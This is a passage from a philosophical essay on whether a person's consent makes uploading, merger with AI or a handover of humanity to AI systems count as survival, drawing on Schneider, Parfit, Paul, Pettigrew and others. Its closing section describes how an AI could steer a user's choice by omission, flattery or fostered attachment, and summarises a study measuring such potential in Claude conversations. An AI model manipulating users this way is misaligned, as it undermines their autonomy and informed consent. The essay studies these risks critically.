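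The other danger remains even if chips can be conscious. A thing's essential properties are the ones it must have as long as it exists, and philosophers disagree about what a person's are. If they are her memories and personality, a big enough change to them ends her. If she is essentially her brain, Merge ends her by replacing it. Schneider writes that knowingly giving up an essential property would be "tantamount to suicide". Most customers would not do it knowingly, though. She warns that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without realising it, in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*.

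The excerpt's main example comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour. A company offers to copy the pattern of his brain into an android, and he happily signs legal agreements that transfer his property to the android. He lies down in the scanner expecting to wake up cured. When a doctor tells him he can come out, he finds that he is still the man with the tumour. The android takes over his life, and the company ships Jake to a colony on the moon to live out his days in comfort.

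The company had persuaded Jake that a person is a pattern, so whoever has his pattern is Jake. But the man on the moon and the android now both have it, and they are no more one person than identical twins are. Schneider considers adding the condition that a person must trace an unbroken path through space and time, which the man on the moon does and the android doesn't. This condition would rule out every kind of uploading as a way to survive, including the kind in which the original dies during the scan.

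Others would tell Jake to mind less. The philosopher Jonny Anomaly explains in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (2008) that Derek Parfit thought personal identity consists of "Relation R" plus uniqueness. Relation R consists of direct psychological links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, and overlapping chains of such links. Jake's android has Relation R to him and lacks only uniqueness, which Parfit thought hardly matters. The 2025 essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* expresses much the same attitude, with roughly equal concern for future selves whether they run on brains or computers. It adds that an upload would tend to drift from the original unless somebody worked to prevent it.

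Jake paid for a replacement if the unbroken path matters, but he got most of what he wanted if Parfit is right. His consent is the same in both cases and does not affect which theory is true.

Schneider's book leaves the choice of theory open. She is blunter in Nautilus, where she says that an upload wouldn't be conscious and that uploading would be suicide, but nobody knows enough about consciousness to be that sure. She still argues, in *The Future of the Mind* (2019), that the future of the mind should be a cultural and individual decision, not one for AI companies to settle. In her view, a person can be entirely free to make this decision and still not survive it.

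### When everyone chooses extinction

A case without uploads avoids these disputes about consciousness and identity. Suppose everyone on Earth, well informed and under no pressure, agrees to have no more children, and the last people live comfortably and die peacefully of old age. Humanity is still extinct, and a test that counted this as survival would not match how anyone else uses the word.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a population would do anything wrong. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, approaches the question through contractualism, which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. She considers four objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end civilisation and rational life, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She thinks a contractualist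 can use only the last two. If she is right, it is hard to see whom a contented final generation would have wronged.

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) that a population that ends itself wrongs the dead. Earlier generations gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, and the population's extinction makes those sacrifices less worthwhile. In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns replies that Kaczmarek and Beard do not make clear what it takes to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She also thinks they rely on an unsupported assumption about "existential benefits", roughly the good of being brought into existence.

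The lack of clarity matters because whether a sacrifice achieved its purpose can depend on how far into the future that purpose extended. A soldier who died in 1944 so that his daughter could live in peace got what he died for, even if her great-grandchildren's generation chooses to have no children. If he died for the whole future of humanity, that choice would mean he did not get what he died for.

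Both sides agree that humanity has ended in this case. They disagree about whether the last generation was entitled to end it. They also disagree about whether that generation could decide this for the next one.

### When everyone hands over to AI

Now suppose these people want successors. Over sixty years, one country after another votes to hand its parliament, companies and laboratories to AI systems its people admire. They then die out contentedly, this time leaving behind the successors they wanted.

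Whether transformed humans are still humanity depends on who "we" are. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, compares two kinds of answer, neither of which depends on consent. If each of us is a human organism, no AI made of chips could be one of us, and we end when those organisms do. If each of us is a mind, and minds can run on chips, then some AIs might be some of us. Sauchelli doubts that current systems qualify, partly because the kind of consciousness that matters may be impossible in digital form.

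Consent would help determine whether humanity survived if being human meant having received authority through a chain of delegation that began with humans. But choosing a successor doesn't make that successor human, just as leaving someone a house doesn't make them family.

Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity is desirable or inevitable, and that people should welcome it. Much of the argument about it concerns process. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Jan Kulveit, 2025) is mostly about why the idea spreads. People who build AI and know the dangers feel torn, and want a story in which they are the heroes. Kulveit writes in an appendix that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about replacement are force or trickery, and neither makes it right.

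He allows for a better kind of handover, one that a much wiser humanity might choose after reflection. He contrasts this with a "handover to moloch", in which competition drives everyone into an outcome that nobody picked. One commenter thought this conceded too much, and guessed that even if humans had reached the limit of their intelligence, most would not want their descendants to dwindle to nothing while AI prospered.

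Kulveit also argues that people today have no right to make such a decision for all potential future humans and against the wishes of their ancestors. Unanimous agreement would answer his complaint about force and trickery but not this one, because even the wiser humanity he imagines would have the same ancestors.

Successionists reply that replacement need not involve force. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. He argued that nobody runs the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He said people can choose to see the AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. But he also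 said it is very important that any change be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

Sutton begins his argument by saying that nobody is in a position to refuse on humanity's behalf. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the change should be voluntary, because people can refuse a voluntary change. Perhaps he means only that each person should be free in her own life. He does advise people to work on their own goals and families instead of trying to control the universe, and he points out that most people have no say over atom bombs either. That position is consistent, but someone who can choose only how to spend her days while AIs take over hasn't agreed to the takeover. Patel responded that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that he would want to know which kind was on offer before agreeing.

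A commenter who favours union with AI gave Kulveit a milder answer, arguing that the charge of force or trickery is too strong because succession could still preserve humanity. Succession would then be a transfer of power, which people could agree to and live through. This makes consent easier to imagine, but only because humans are no longer being replaced.

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander considers both how humans might be replaced and what would replace them. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace people by force. In a future he calls optimistic, the humans left on Earth may die out because they find sexbots more fun than real relationships. But he hopes that the successors will be conscious, live as separate individuals, and care about art, science and philosophy. An unconscious machine that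 turned the galaxy into paperclips would presumably not satisfy him, even if people had approved it in a fair vote.

### Asking only that there be no catastrophe

Someone could defend the consent test by saying that the AI's developers wanted only to prevent a catastrophe, meaning something that happens to people against their will, and didn't need a theory of survival for that. An AI with this aim doesn't have to settle whether people survive uploading. It checks whether anyone has forced or deceived the customers, and if nobody has, it doesn't interfere.

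The consent test has some merit. An AI that kept people alive by overriding all their choices would itself be a catastrophe. Some definitions reflect this. Sauchelli quotes one by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, on which humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, nearly goes extinct, or loses its autonomy. Other definitions can count a loss as a catastrophe even if nobody objected to it. Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, and a unanimous decision to die out would probably cause such a loss.

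Ruth's failed upload is the bigger problem. If a billion people took the same risk and no conscious mind came out, it would be the worst accident in history, even if the clinics had told them everything anyone knew. A plane crash is likewise a disaster even though the passengers consented to fly, because they agreed to the risk of a crash and not to the crash itself.

A defender can repair the rule by requiring people to agree to the outcome itself. But then the AI has to determine what the outcome is, including whether the uploads are conscious. The modest target may be a good guide to when an AI should use force, but it doesn't settle who is still alive.

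### Adding a minimum of continuity

Another defence accepts this and requires both that the person chose the transformation and that some minimum of her carries over, such as a conscious mind that remembers her life and still cares about some of the same things. This deals with the failed upload and the empty planet. It also brings back part of the end-state test, so someone has to decide what the minimum is.

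In remarks reported by TNW (2019), Schneider asked whether the line for replacing neurons falls at 15 per cent or 75, and said any choice seems arbitrary. Sauchelli lists other questions a theory has to settle, such as which mental states count, how many links are needed, and whether they have to form something like a life story.

Slow change can also preserve one of Parfit's two psychological relations without preserving the other. The uploaded Ruth found human company tedious after fifty years of small changes. If survival requires only overlapping chains of strong links, she survived, because each day's version was strongly linked to the one before. If it requires many direct links to the woman of 68, she may not have survived, but an old man who has forgotten most of his boyhood may fail the same test.

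Perhaps each person could set her own minimum in advance. Anomaly retells Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit land and means to give it to the peasants. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he signs a contract that commits him to the gift, and he asks his wife to treat the man who may one day want to cancel it as somebody else. Ruth could leave a similar instruction about her brother and Schubert, and a judge could learn from it what she cared about. But the instruction couldn't settle whether she survives. If it could, anyone could guarantee their own survival through any change by declaring that only something trivial, such as their signature, was essential to them.

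A rough minimum would still be useful, since ruling out an empty planet doesn't require an exact percentage. A program with no experiences is harder to rule out because it may look and sound exactly like one that has them.

The neighbour is a deeper problem for this defence. His mind came through the upload intact, but he never agreed to it, so he fails a test that requires both consent and continuity. That is the right result if the question is whether the upload was acceptable, but the wrong one if the question is whether he survived, because he is alive. Continuity alone is enough to tell who survived, unless choosing a change is part of what makes someone the same person afterwards.

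### Being the same person by governing oneself

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, a 1989 reply to Parfit, Christine Korsgaard argues that a person is unified by the need to act and choose as one agent. She is willing to suppose that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time, and asks why anyone counts as one person even at a single moment. She begins with patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons have disconnected. If the two hemispheres had conflicting desires and each tried to control the limbs, the body could not act effectively. People each have only one body to act with, so they have to settle their conflicts, and when they deliberate they think of themselves as choosing among their desires.

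Careers and friendships take years, so anyone who pursues them also has to treat her future self as the one who will continue them. Korsgaard compares a person to a state, which exists only where the people in a territory have adopted a way of making decisions together.

On this view, a person's survival depends less on what her body is made of than on whether she carries on her life. Korsgaard discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's imaginary society, in which people over thirty get a replica body made of new matter every year. Korsgaard thinks that someone who kept up her plans and relationships through these replacements would be a single person.

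Korsgaard cares more about who makes the changes. She suspects that the victim in philosophers' stories about mad surgeons who alter someone's character seems lost partly because the change came from outside. A coward who chose surgery to become brave could be very different afterwards and still be himself. If wholly external forces had changed him, the continuity that matters would be gone. On this view, self-direction is part of survival, as the consent test requires.

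Korsgaard's account helps less with the four uploads than one might hope. The AI did something terrible to the neighbour, but it left his beliefs, plans and character alone. He wakes up and tries to resume his life, so he has probably survived, like the people in Nagel's story. Ruth's failed upload is a stranger case. Korsgaard holds that consciousness is a feature of activities such as looking, thinking and remembering, and that being conscious is just being able to do them. She is writing about animals, but if the same is true of programs, a program that really did all these things would have to be conscious, and one of Schneider's two dangers would disappear. If the program only imitates these activities, nobody is there to govern anything, and Ruth's choice to have the procedure doesn't help her.

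A whole population can also choose a change for itself and not survive it. In August 1990 the East German parliament voted to join West Germany, and six weeks later East Germany no longer existed. The state made this decision by its own procedures and could make no decisions afterwards. A population that votes for extinction is in the same position, and perhaps one that votes to give up its power to decide anything is too.

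In other cases Korsgaard's condition looks too strict. A stroke may leave a gentle woman short-tempered. She had no part in the change, but her husband still treats her as his wife. In a note, Korsgaard raises the related problem of people who change drastically after tragedy or trauma. She leaves it open, saying only that people distinguish, in their own lives, between changing themselves and having a change imposed on them.

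Anomaly objects that projects and friendships may last only a few months or years, so our need for them can't show that one person spans a whole life, and it shows even less about unusual cases. He also objects to Korsgaard's claim that the practical and theoretical points of view are equally legitimate. If they were, Picasso at 75 might both be and not be the same person as Picasso at 25. People may have to think of themselves as single agents when they deliberate, but it doesn't follow that they are single agents.

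Anomaly's best point is that people need facts about their options in order to choose between them. Someone deciding between the A train and the Q train to Brooklyn relies on facts about where the trains go, and deliberating won't change the routes. Someone who becomes convinced that a teleporter is a means of travel, not suicide, gains a reason to use it. Ruth, in the clinic's waiting room, wants to know whether she would survive the procedure. Telling her that she is more likely to survive it if she chooses it doesn't help her decide.

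## Whether a person can know enough to choose

Suppose the clinic could assure Ruth that she would survive the upload. She still wouldn't know what living as a program is like, because nothing in her eighty years resembles it. She might also wake up with different values and judge the result by those. Valid consent requires adequate information. If nobody can have that about a change this deep, nobody can validly consent to it, and every radical transformation would fail the process test at the start.

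### Choosing to become a vampire

The American philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem famous with her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). In its first chapter, *Becoming a Vampire*, you get one chance to accept a painless bite that would make you immortal, strong and elegant for good, but you would have to drink blood and keep out of the sun. All your friends have already accepted. They say that they would never go back and that modern vampires drink the blood of cows and chickens, but they can't describe their new life to a human.

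Paul thinks a human can't imagine being a vampire, and so can't decide whether to become one by imagining both lives and choosing the one they prefer, as most people would want to. Becoming a vampire would also change what a person wants, so the enthusiasm of friends who have already done it may show only that people enjoy being vampires once they are vampires.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches something that a person can learn only by having it, such as the taste of durian, a pungent Asian fruit. An experience is personally transformative if it changes the person's core preferences or values. A transformative experience does both. Tasting durian doesn't change core preferences or values, so a tourist can decide whether to try it by tossing a coin. Paul thinks that having a first child is usually transformative in both ways. A cochlear implant may be too,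 for a man who was born deaf and has built his life in the Deaf community.

Paul accepts that science and other people's reports can help with such choices. Someone could even decide based only on how people in general respond. But Paul finds this unsatisfying, because they would be leaving their own point of view out of a decision about their own life.

In the standard theory of rational choice, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Paul objects that the person can't determine these values. Villiger's overview of the debate, *Transformative Experience* (2024), identifies three assumptions behind this objection: that values are real mental states which a person consults when deliberating, that how a life feels from the inside matters a great deal, and that a person has to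 find out how it feels by imagining it.

Critics have attacked all three. Some think considerations other than how it would feel can settle the choice. A mathematician, for example, might upload to finish a proof and not much mind what it felt like. Villiger sides with Paul here, because an unknown feeling could always turn out bad enough to outweigh everything else. That seems right for uploading, which could result in permanent terror.

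Other critics think people can imagine more than Paul allows. Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This finding is somewhat reassuring for prospective parents but less useful to Ruth, because nobody has yet compared an upload's feelings with what the patient predicted.

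### From vampires to enhancement

Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply Paul's argument to enhancement, using three premises:

1. A choice is rational, by the chooser's own values, only if she considers enough substantial information.
2. By definition, nobody can get enough of that information about a transformative experience before choosing it.
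3. Some enhancements are transformative experiences or lead to them.

It follows that a person sometimes cannot rationally choose to be enhanced.

A game show example illustrates the first premise. A contestant who wants money must choose between an orange, fluffy box and a purple, shiny one. She knows plenty about the boxes, but none of it helps her choose until the host tells her that the purple box always holds more money.

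Lyreskog and McKeown support the third premise with the example of astronauts. Many astronauts say that seeing the Earth from space profoundly changed how they understood themselves and other people. The change did not always make them happier. Buzz Aldrin came back from the Moon without a sense of purpose and struggled with alcoholism for years. Later astronauts could read such accounts before they flew, but the experience still seems to have transformed them. People considering a radical enhancement have no such accounts, since nobody has ever had an IQ of 500. Lyreskog and McKeown think that uploading and joining several minds are also impossible to comprehend in advance.

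Their conclusion covers only some enhancements, and only choices that aim at the best result by the chooser's own values. A person who wants to explore a new state of mind, or to stay with friends who have already changed, may still have a good reason to choose an enhancement. They also point out that someone who declines an enhancement knows what she is keeping. This gives a healthy person some reason for caution, but Ruth's heart is failing, so she can't keep the life she has.

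Vukov (2021), in *Rationality and Cognitive Enhancement*, concludes that it is never rational to choose massive cognitive enhancement for oneself. Vukov argues that a person who decides by what enhanced life would feel like is relying on something she can't know, but if she decides by other results, she ignores what that life would feel like, which ought to count.

The second half of the dilemma looks too strong, because an unknown feeling can matter to a choice without deciding it. A man who jumps from a burning ship has no idea what the water will feel like, and he may care about that, but he isn't irrational to jump.

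*Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience* (Tubig and Klein, 2024) offers a little evidence about what people can imagine. It reports early findings from interviews about neurostimulation, the use of electricity to change brain activity. The interviewees were at risk of dementia, because of family history or a genetic test result, and each had a close relative with the condition. None had an enhanced mind. They watched short videos about imaginary implants, including one that would make their short-term memory better than it had ever been.

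The interviewees could discuss the ethics of such devices in general, but some had trouble picturing themselves with one. One person liked the thought of getting back the mind they had at 20, but said of going beyond that, "I have no idea what that would be like."

Tubig and Klein consider two explanations. The videos may have contained too little detail, or enhancement may be a transformative experience, in which case no amount of detail would have been enough. They think the second is plausible, but their interviews can't rule out the first. The interviewee's remark suggests that the difficulty begins for Ruth with the expanded memory, which would be new to her, since her first implant would restore a memory she used to have.

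Tubig and Klein also think testimony still has value. They cite the case of AJ, a woman who remembers her own past in extraordinary detail and finds it a burden, like a film that never stops. Her account corrects the natural assumption that more memory is always better, though it doesn't let anyone else feel what she feels. Relatives of people with dementia have useful knowledge too, because they have watched what losing words does to someone's confidence.

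### Putting numbers on the unknown

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew answers Paul with what he calls the fine-graining response. A person who doesn't know what she will value can treat her future values as uncertain, like tomorrow's weather. She lists the values she might turn out to have, gives each a probability, and calculates as usual.

Take Owen, who is forty, healthy, and thinking of merging with an AI. He thinks that merger would be worth 10 to him if he loved it, 4 if he merely got used to it, and −20 if he hated it. Staying as he is would be worth 3. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected value of merging is

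0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × (−20) = 2.2

and he should stay as he is. If they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected value is 5.2 and he should merge. He doesn't need anything like that large a change to reverse the answer. Moving just under three percentage points from the worst outcome to the best is enough.

So Owen needs good probabilities, but it is hard to see where he could get them if he is the first person to merge. Prospective parents can learn from billions of other parents. Owen could look at animal experiments, patients with simpler implants, or people who have been through other upheavals, but he would be guessing which of these resembled merger. An AI could give him exact figures, but it would have no more cases of merger to learn from than he has. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience*, some data suggest that people may estimate the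 value of unknown outcomes from values they already have. If Owen did this, his 10 and −20 partly reflect his present life.

Owen's list of possibilities may also be incomplete. Decision theorists use "awareness growth" to mean the discovery of possibilities a person had not considered, and Villiger notes that some see transformative experience as a case of it. Owen gave no probability to finding, after the merger, that "loving it" no longer described anything in him.

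Later customers would be better informed, but a few successes would be limited evidence that merger is safe. If merger made one person in five miserable, there would still be about an 11% chance that none of the first ten would be miserable. The vampire problem would also remain, because a merged person who rates merger at 10 is using the values she has after merging.

Pettigrew himself has become less confident in his reply. In *Transformative experiences and choosing when you don't know what you value* (2023), he explains that he no longer accepts the standard theory and prefers something closer to one by Lara Buchak, which allows people to be averse to risk. On this theory, a person starts with the value of the worst outcome. She then adds each step up to a better one, after multiplying it by a function of her chance of doing at least that well. A quite cautious person might use the square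 of that chance. With the more favourable probabilities, Owen's sum becomes

−20 + 0.9² × 24 + 0.6² × 6 = 1.6

which is below 3, so he should stay after all.

Pettigrew's own example, about adopting a child, shows a deeper problem. He imagines that he is one of two types of person but doesn't know which. For the easy-going type, adoption is worth 1 whatever the child is like. For the other type, it is worth 25 if the child's character resembles his own and −7 if it doesn't. Remaining childless is worth 0, and all the possibilities are equally likely. On the standard theory, adoption has an expected value of 5.

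Suppose he is cautious in the same way as Owen. Adoption would be worth 1 if he knew he was easy-going, and −7 + 0.5² × 32, which is also 1, if he knew he was the other type. Either way, he should adopt. But he doesn't know which type he is, so he puts both into one calculation and gets −7 + 0.75² × 8 + 0.25² × 24, or −1, which means he should not adopt. Pettigrew calls this untenable and concludes that transformative experiences are a real problem for theories like Buchak's.

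The fine-graining response covers only what Owen doesn't yet know about his values. Pettigrew handles the chance that merger will change those values separately, with what *Value of risk in transformative experience* calls the aggregate utility solution. Roughly, it takes a weighted average of the values of a person's earlier and later selves. Suppose Owen would rate merged life at 10 afterwards but rates it at −5 now. The average exceeds 3 only if his later self gets more than about 53% of the weight, and he can't work out the right weight from anything about merger. The same paper objects that the risk of becoming someone you now find morally objectionable matters in itself, and that a standard way of measuring value misses this.

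A judge could still ask Owen to try the calculation, since he would see how much depends on the chance of misery. But she couldn't require the right answer before accepting his consent, because specialists disagree about which formula to use and nobody has the numbers to put in it.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is to choose based on whether you want to discover who you would become. You can know that before becoming a vampire, even though you can't know whether you would enjoy being one.

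Villiger reports that this proposal has won little support. If an unknown feeling can outweigh every other reason, it can presumably outweigh curiosity too. It is also unclear what sort of value discovery has. If the value comes from how discovering feels, nobody can know it in advance, and if it comes from something else, it is one of the reasons that Paul thought insufficient. Curiosity also would not help Ruth choose between uploading and merger, because she would discover something either way.

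Most people who want to be transformed probably have motives other than discovery. Lyreskog and McKeown say that the desire for discovery is largely absent from writing that supports enhancement, which focuses on longer lives and better minds. Ruth, for example, wants to stay alive and see her brother.

Still, someone who chooses for the sake of discovery has understood her situation, because she knows that she doesn't know what will happen. A customer who is certain that he will love being uploaded has understood less, even if his expected-value calculation is flawless.

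### Whether consent has to be rational

People often make valid choices without knowing what the result will be like, as when they decide to have children. A singer with throat cancer may agree to have her larynx removed even though she can't imagine what life without her voice will be like, and people still accept her consent as valid.

The singer's consent would count even if she were choosing badly. Under English law, no one may treat an adult as incapable of deciding merely because the decision is unwise. According to a post on a BMJ medical ethics blog, informed consent has never required people to know exactly who they will become, only that they receive the relevant clinical information, understand it and weigh it voluntarily. Lyreskog and McKeown doubt that their argument justifies a ban, because society doesn't forbid people to become parents or fly to the Moon.

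Jacobs, in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (2023), thinks this overlooks a real difference between ordinary and transformative treatments. A patient choosing between ordinary treatments doesn't know which outcome she will get, but she knows roughly what each would mean for her. With a transformative treatment, she doesn't know what some of the possible outcomes would mean for her.

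In *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, Villiger argues that patients can often know enough to give informed consent to psychedelic therapy, even though they can't anticipate the drug experience. They know that they can't bear to go on as they are, and trials suggest that the treatment can change this, with benefits that outweigh the risks, at least for patients like those in the trials and in tightly controlled settings. Villiger extends the argument to other transformative treatments.

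The argument works well for Ruth's first implant, provided that the implant has been through good trials. She wants to stop forgetting names, and she can understand what the implant is for without knowing how it will feel. The argument works less well for the upload, because she knows that she wants to escape death, but it is uncertain whether uploading would let her. Owen has nothing to escape, so he can't use the argument.

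Their consent can still be valid if the clinic tells them honestly that nobody knows the result. But, like the airline passengers, they have then agreed to a risk and not to whatever comes of it. This weakens a test that relies on their choice to make the result acceptable. The less Owen could foresee about the merged man, the less that man was shaped by Owen's choice and the more by whoever designed the merger.

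This is a reason to look for continuing self-direction as well as consent at the start. *Consent in flux*, an article about brain-computer interfaces, treats consent as something a person must keep endorsing. It argues that a long-term implant may become part of how its user acts and experiences her body, which changes the conditions under which she first agreed. That the experience is transformative isn't enough to show this, since childbirth and serious illness can be transformative too. A judge should therefore ask Owen again as the merger proceeds, though his approval will count for less if the merger produced it.

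### A right to find out for oneself

Other people may think Owen is making a mistake and want to stop him. *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy* (Akhlaghi, 2022) asks when people may interfere with a choice like his. In one example, Adam is considering becoming a father, and his brother Charlie wonders whether to prevent it. Charlie can't justify interfering by appealing to Adam's best interests, because neither brother knows what fatherhood would be like for Adam or what Adam would want afterwards. Charlie's own experience as a father doesn't settle it, since fatherhood might bring one brother joy and the other regret.

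Akhlaghi proposes that people have a right to "revelatory autonomy", meaning they may decide for themselves whether to discover who they will become. This right rests on the value of self-authorship, or helping to make oneself. Others have a duty not to interfere unless something morally weightier overrides it. For example, anyone may stop a man who wants to learn what a killing spree is like. The right is stronger when a choice is more likely to change a person's core values, so it protects the choice to go to university more strongly than the choice to eat a first cheeseburger.

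Lyreskog and McKeown treat a choice as flawed when the chooser doesn't know how it will turn out, whereas Akhlaghi thinks the chooser has a right to find out. So an AI would need a much better reason to close the clinic than its prediction that Owen would regret merging.

Akhlaghi counts even rational persuasion as interference. Charlie could violate Adam's right by arguing too early or too forcefully, or by talking as if he knew what fatherhood would be like for Adam. But according to a summary by Christ's College, Cambridge, Akhlaghi allows some advice that the person has asked for, such as factual information, so an honest AI could still answer Owen's factual questions. Consent also requires some information that Owen hasn't asked for. If the clinic knows that one customer in five ends up miserable, it has to tell him.

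Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, reject Akhlaghi's proposed right, arguing that it can't hold for a wide range of transformative choices and would also protect many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. They think his account handles the problem of ignorance no better than the accounts he rejects. They also object that he calls the right highly plausible and then derives the duty from it without a separate argument. Yet they accept what they take to be his main insight, that interfering with transformative choices, even by argument, is justified much less often than people suppose. An AI could act on that insight without settling whether the right exists.

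Akhlaghi asks only about people who try to prevent a transformation. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, accepts the right Akhlaghi defends and adds the opposite one, a right to stay as one is. Silver's main example adapts *The Terminator*, in which Sarah Connor's future son will lead the human resistance against intelligent machines. In Silver's version, a visitor from the future demands that she become pregnant for humanity's sake. Silver thinks the demand wrongs her, even though she may be obliged to agree. In a more ordinary example, someone takes a job in a very different culture and expects their spouse to come along.

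This second right matters at least as much for merger. An AI that never stopped anyone from merging, but pressed every hesitant person to do it, would violate Silver's right even though it could fully respect Akhlaghi's. Neither right makes the person who holds it any better informed, though, so Owen may be fully entitled to decide without having any idea what he is deciding.

### What a judge should require

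Nobody could pass a test that required knowing what being a program is like, but a judge can reasonably require that Ruth and the clinic have learned what they could.

The clinic should disclose what it knows about failures, who will control the software, how earlier patients' values changed, and whether those patients were pleased. It should also list what nobody knows. Psychedelic therapy offers a partial model. A review, *Ethical issues with psychedelic-assisted treatments in psychiatry*, describes clear disclosure of risks as essential but complicated, because the drugs may change a patient's beliefs and personality in unpredictable ways. A European Psychiatric Association policy paper, *Use of psychedelic treatments in psychiatric clinical practice*, calls for enhanced consent methods for a similar reason.

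Then someone independent of the clinic should test what Ruth has understood. She could explain in her own words how the upload might go wrong, and describe a version of herself who would be content afterwards but whom she would dislike now. If she can say only that everyone loves it, she isn't ready. Lyreskog and McKeown suggest that people considering radical enhancement should have a network of co-decision-makers, like the support some people with dementia receive. Her brother would be an obvious choice, as long as he helped her decide rather than deciding for her.

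Reports from earlier patients should cover those who regretted the change and those who dropped out halfway, and all the reports need careful reading. Villiger cites evidence that people with paraplegia, kidney failure or cancer rate their own wellbeing higher than healthy people imagine it would be. Healthy people might misjudge what illness is like, or illness might change what people count as wellbeing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions that transformed people may also lose their sense of what their old lives were like. A judge should therefore ask the patients' families as well, and look for facts that don't depend on the patients' new values, such as whether they still visit their friends.

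A reversible trial can teach Owen more than any report, because he would be learning about himself. In *The ethical use of therapeutic touch in psychedelic-assisted therapy*, an interview study, several of the researchers interviewed thought that a written explanation and a form were not enough. They wanted participants to have a chance to discuss the touch beforehand and possibly practise it. Owen could link to the AI for an hour, disconnect, and decide a week later. The trial is useful only if disconnecting returns him to his earlier state, and an hour won't show him what ten years would do. If he can wait, he may learn more by letting others go first.

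The first person to merge has no predecessors to ask, so a judge should insist on the trial. Ruth can't have a real trial of uploading. If the scan destroyed her brain, she couldn't come back. If it left her brain intact, she would be in Jake Sullivan's position, still in the clinic while the copy had the new life. She could ask the copy what that life was like, but she would be no better off than the human with the vampire friends.

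## How far AI systems already shape people's choices

Much of what Ruth and Owen learn before they decide will probably come from an AI. The AI could change Owen's answer with very little influence, because a shift of about three percentage points in his estimates was enough to reverse it.

The AI could influence Owen's choice without lying to him. It could tell him true things about merger but leave out those that count against it, or it could argue openly for merger. It could agree too readily, telling him he is exactly right when he says his slow brain has held him back all his life. He might also grow attached to it. If he has talked to it every night since his divorce, merger would mean never having to be apart from it. Or he might let it decide, asking what he should do and then doing it.

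Consent is manufactured only when someone chooses their influence in order to get agreement, so some of this doesn't qualify. If an AI flatters everyone about everything, the flattery isn't chosen to get Owen to merge, but he could still end up merged because of it.

### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on flattery, attachment and people handing decisions to AI. It analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the work at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product.

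Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. People's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor's potential to disempower a patient, which comes from both controlling his prescriptions and explaining his illness to him. Whether the doctor actually disempowers him depends on how she uses that position.

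To protect privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those with little relevance, such as requests for help with code, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of potential. For example, a user with ordinary symptoms might fear a rare disease. The conversation would be rated "none" if Claude said that many conditions cause such symptoms and suggested seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirmed the disease without any caveat.

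The paper reports the first rate in the table as 0.076% of conversations and the other two as between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The rounded figures come from Anthropic's summary. The last column counts conversations with signs that the distortion actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

| What the AI may distort | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
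|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes moderate cases, which is why its figure for actions is slightly higher than the severe rate.

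These rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But the researchers had deliberately picked many conversations that looked severe, and a sample of 50 is too small to show how often Opus wrongly rates an ordinary conversation as severe. One such mistake in every 2,000 conversations would account for about two thirds of the severe cases in the first row. The method also misses some cases. In a separate check, Haiku discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full process rated moderate or severe on at least one kind of potential.

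A rate per conversation also understates the risk to a person who has many conversations. If the risk were the same in every conversation, someone who talked to Claude three times a day for a year would have about a 57% chance of at least one with severe potential to distort their beliefs. But the risk varies a lot. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. A conversation about uploading would belong with the personal topics. The potential also rose with the user's vulnerability, and Ruth is vulnerable because she is 80 and has a failing heart.

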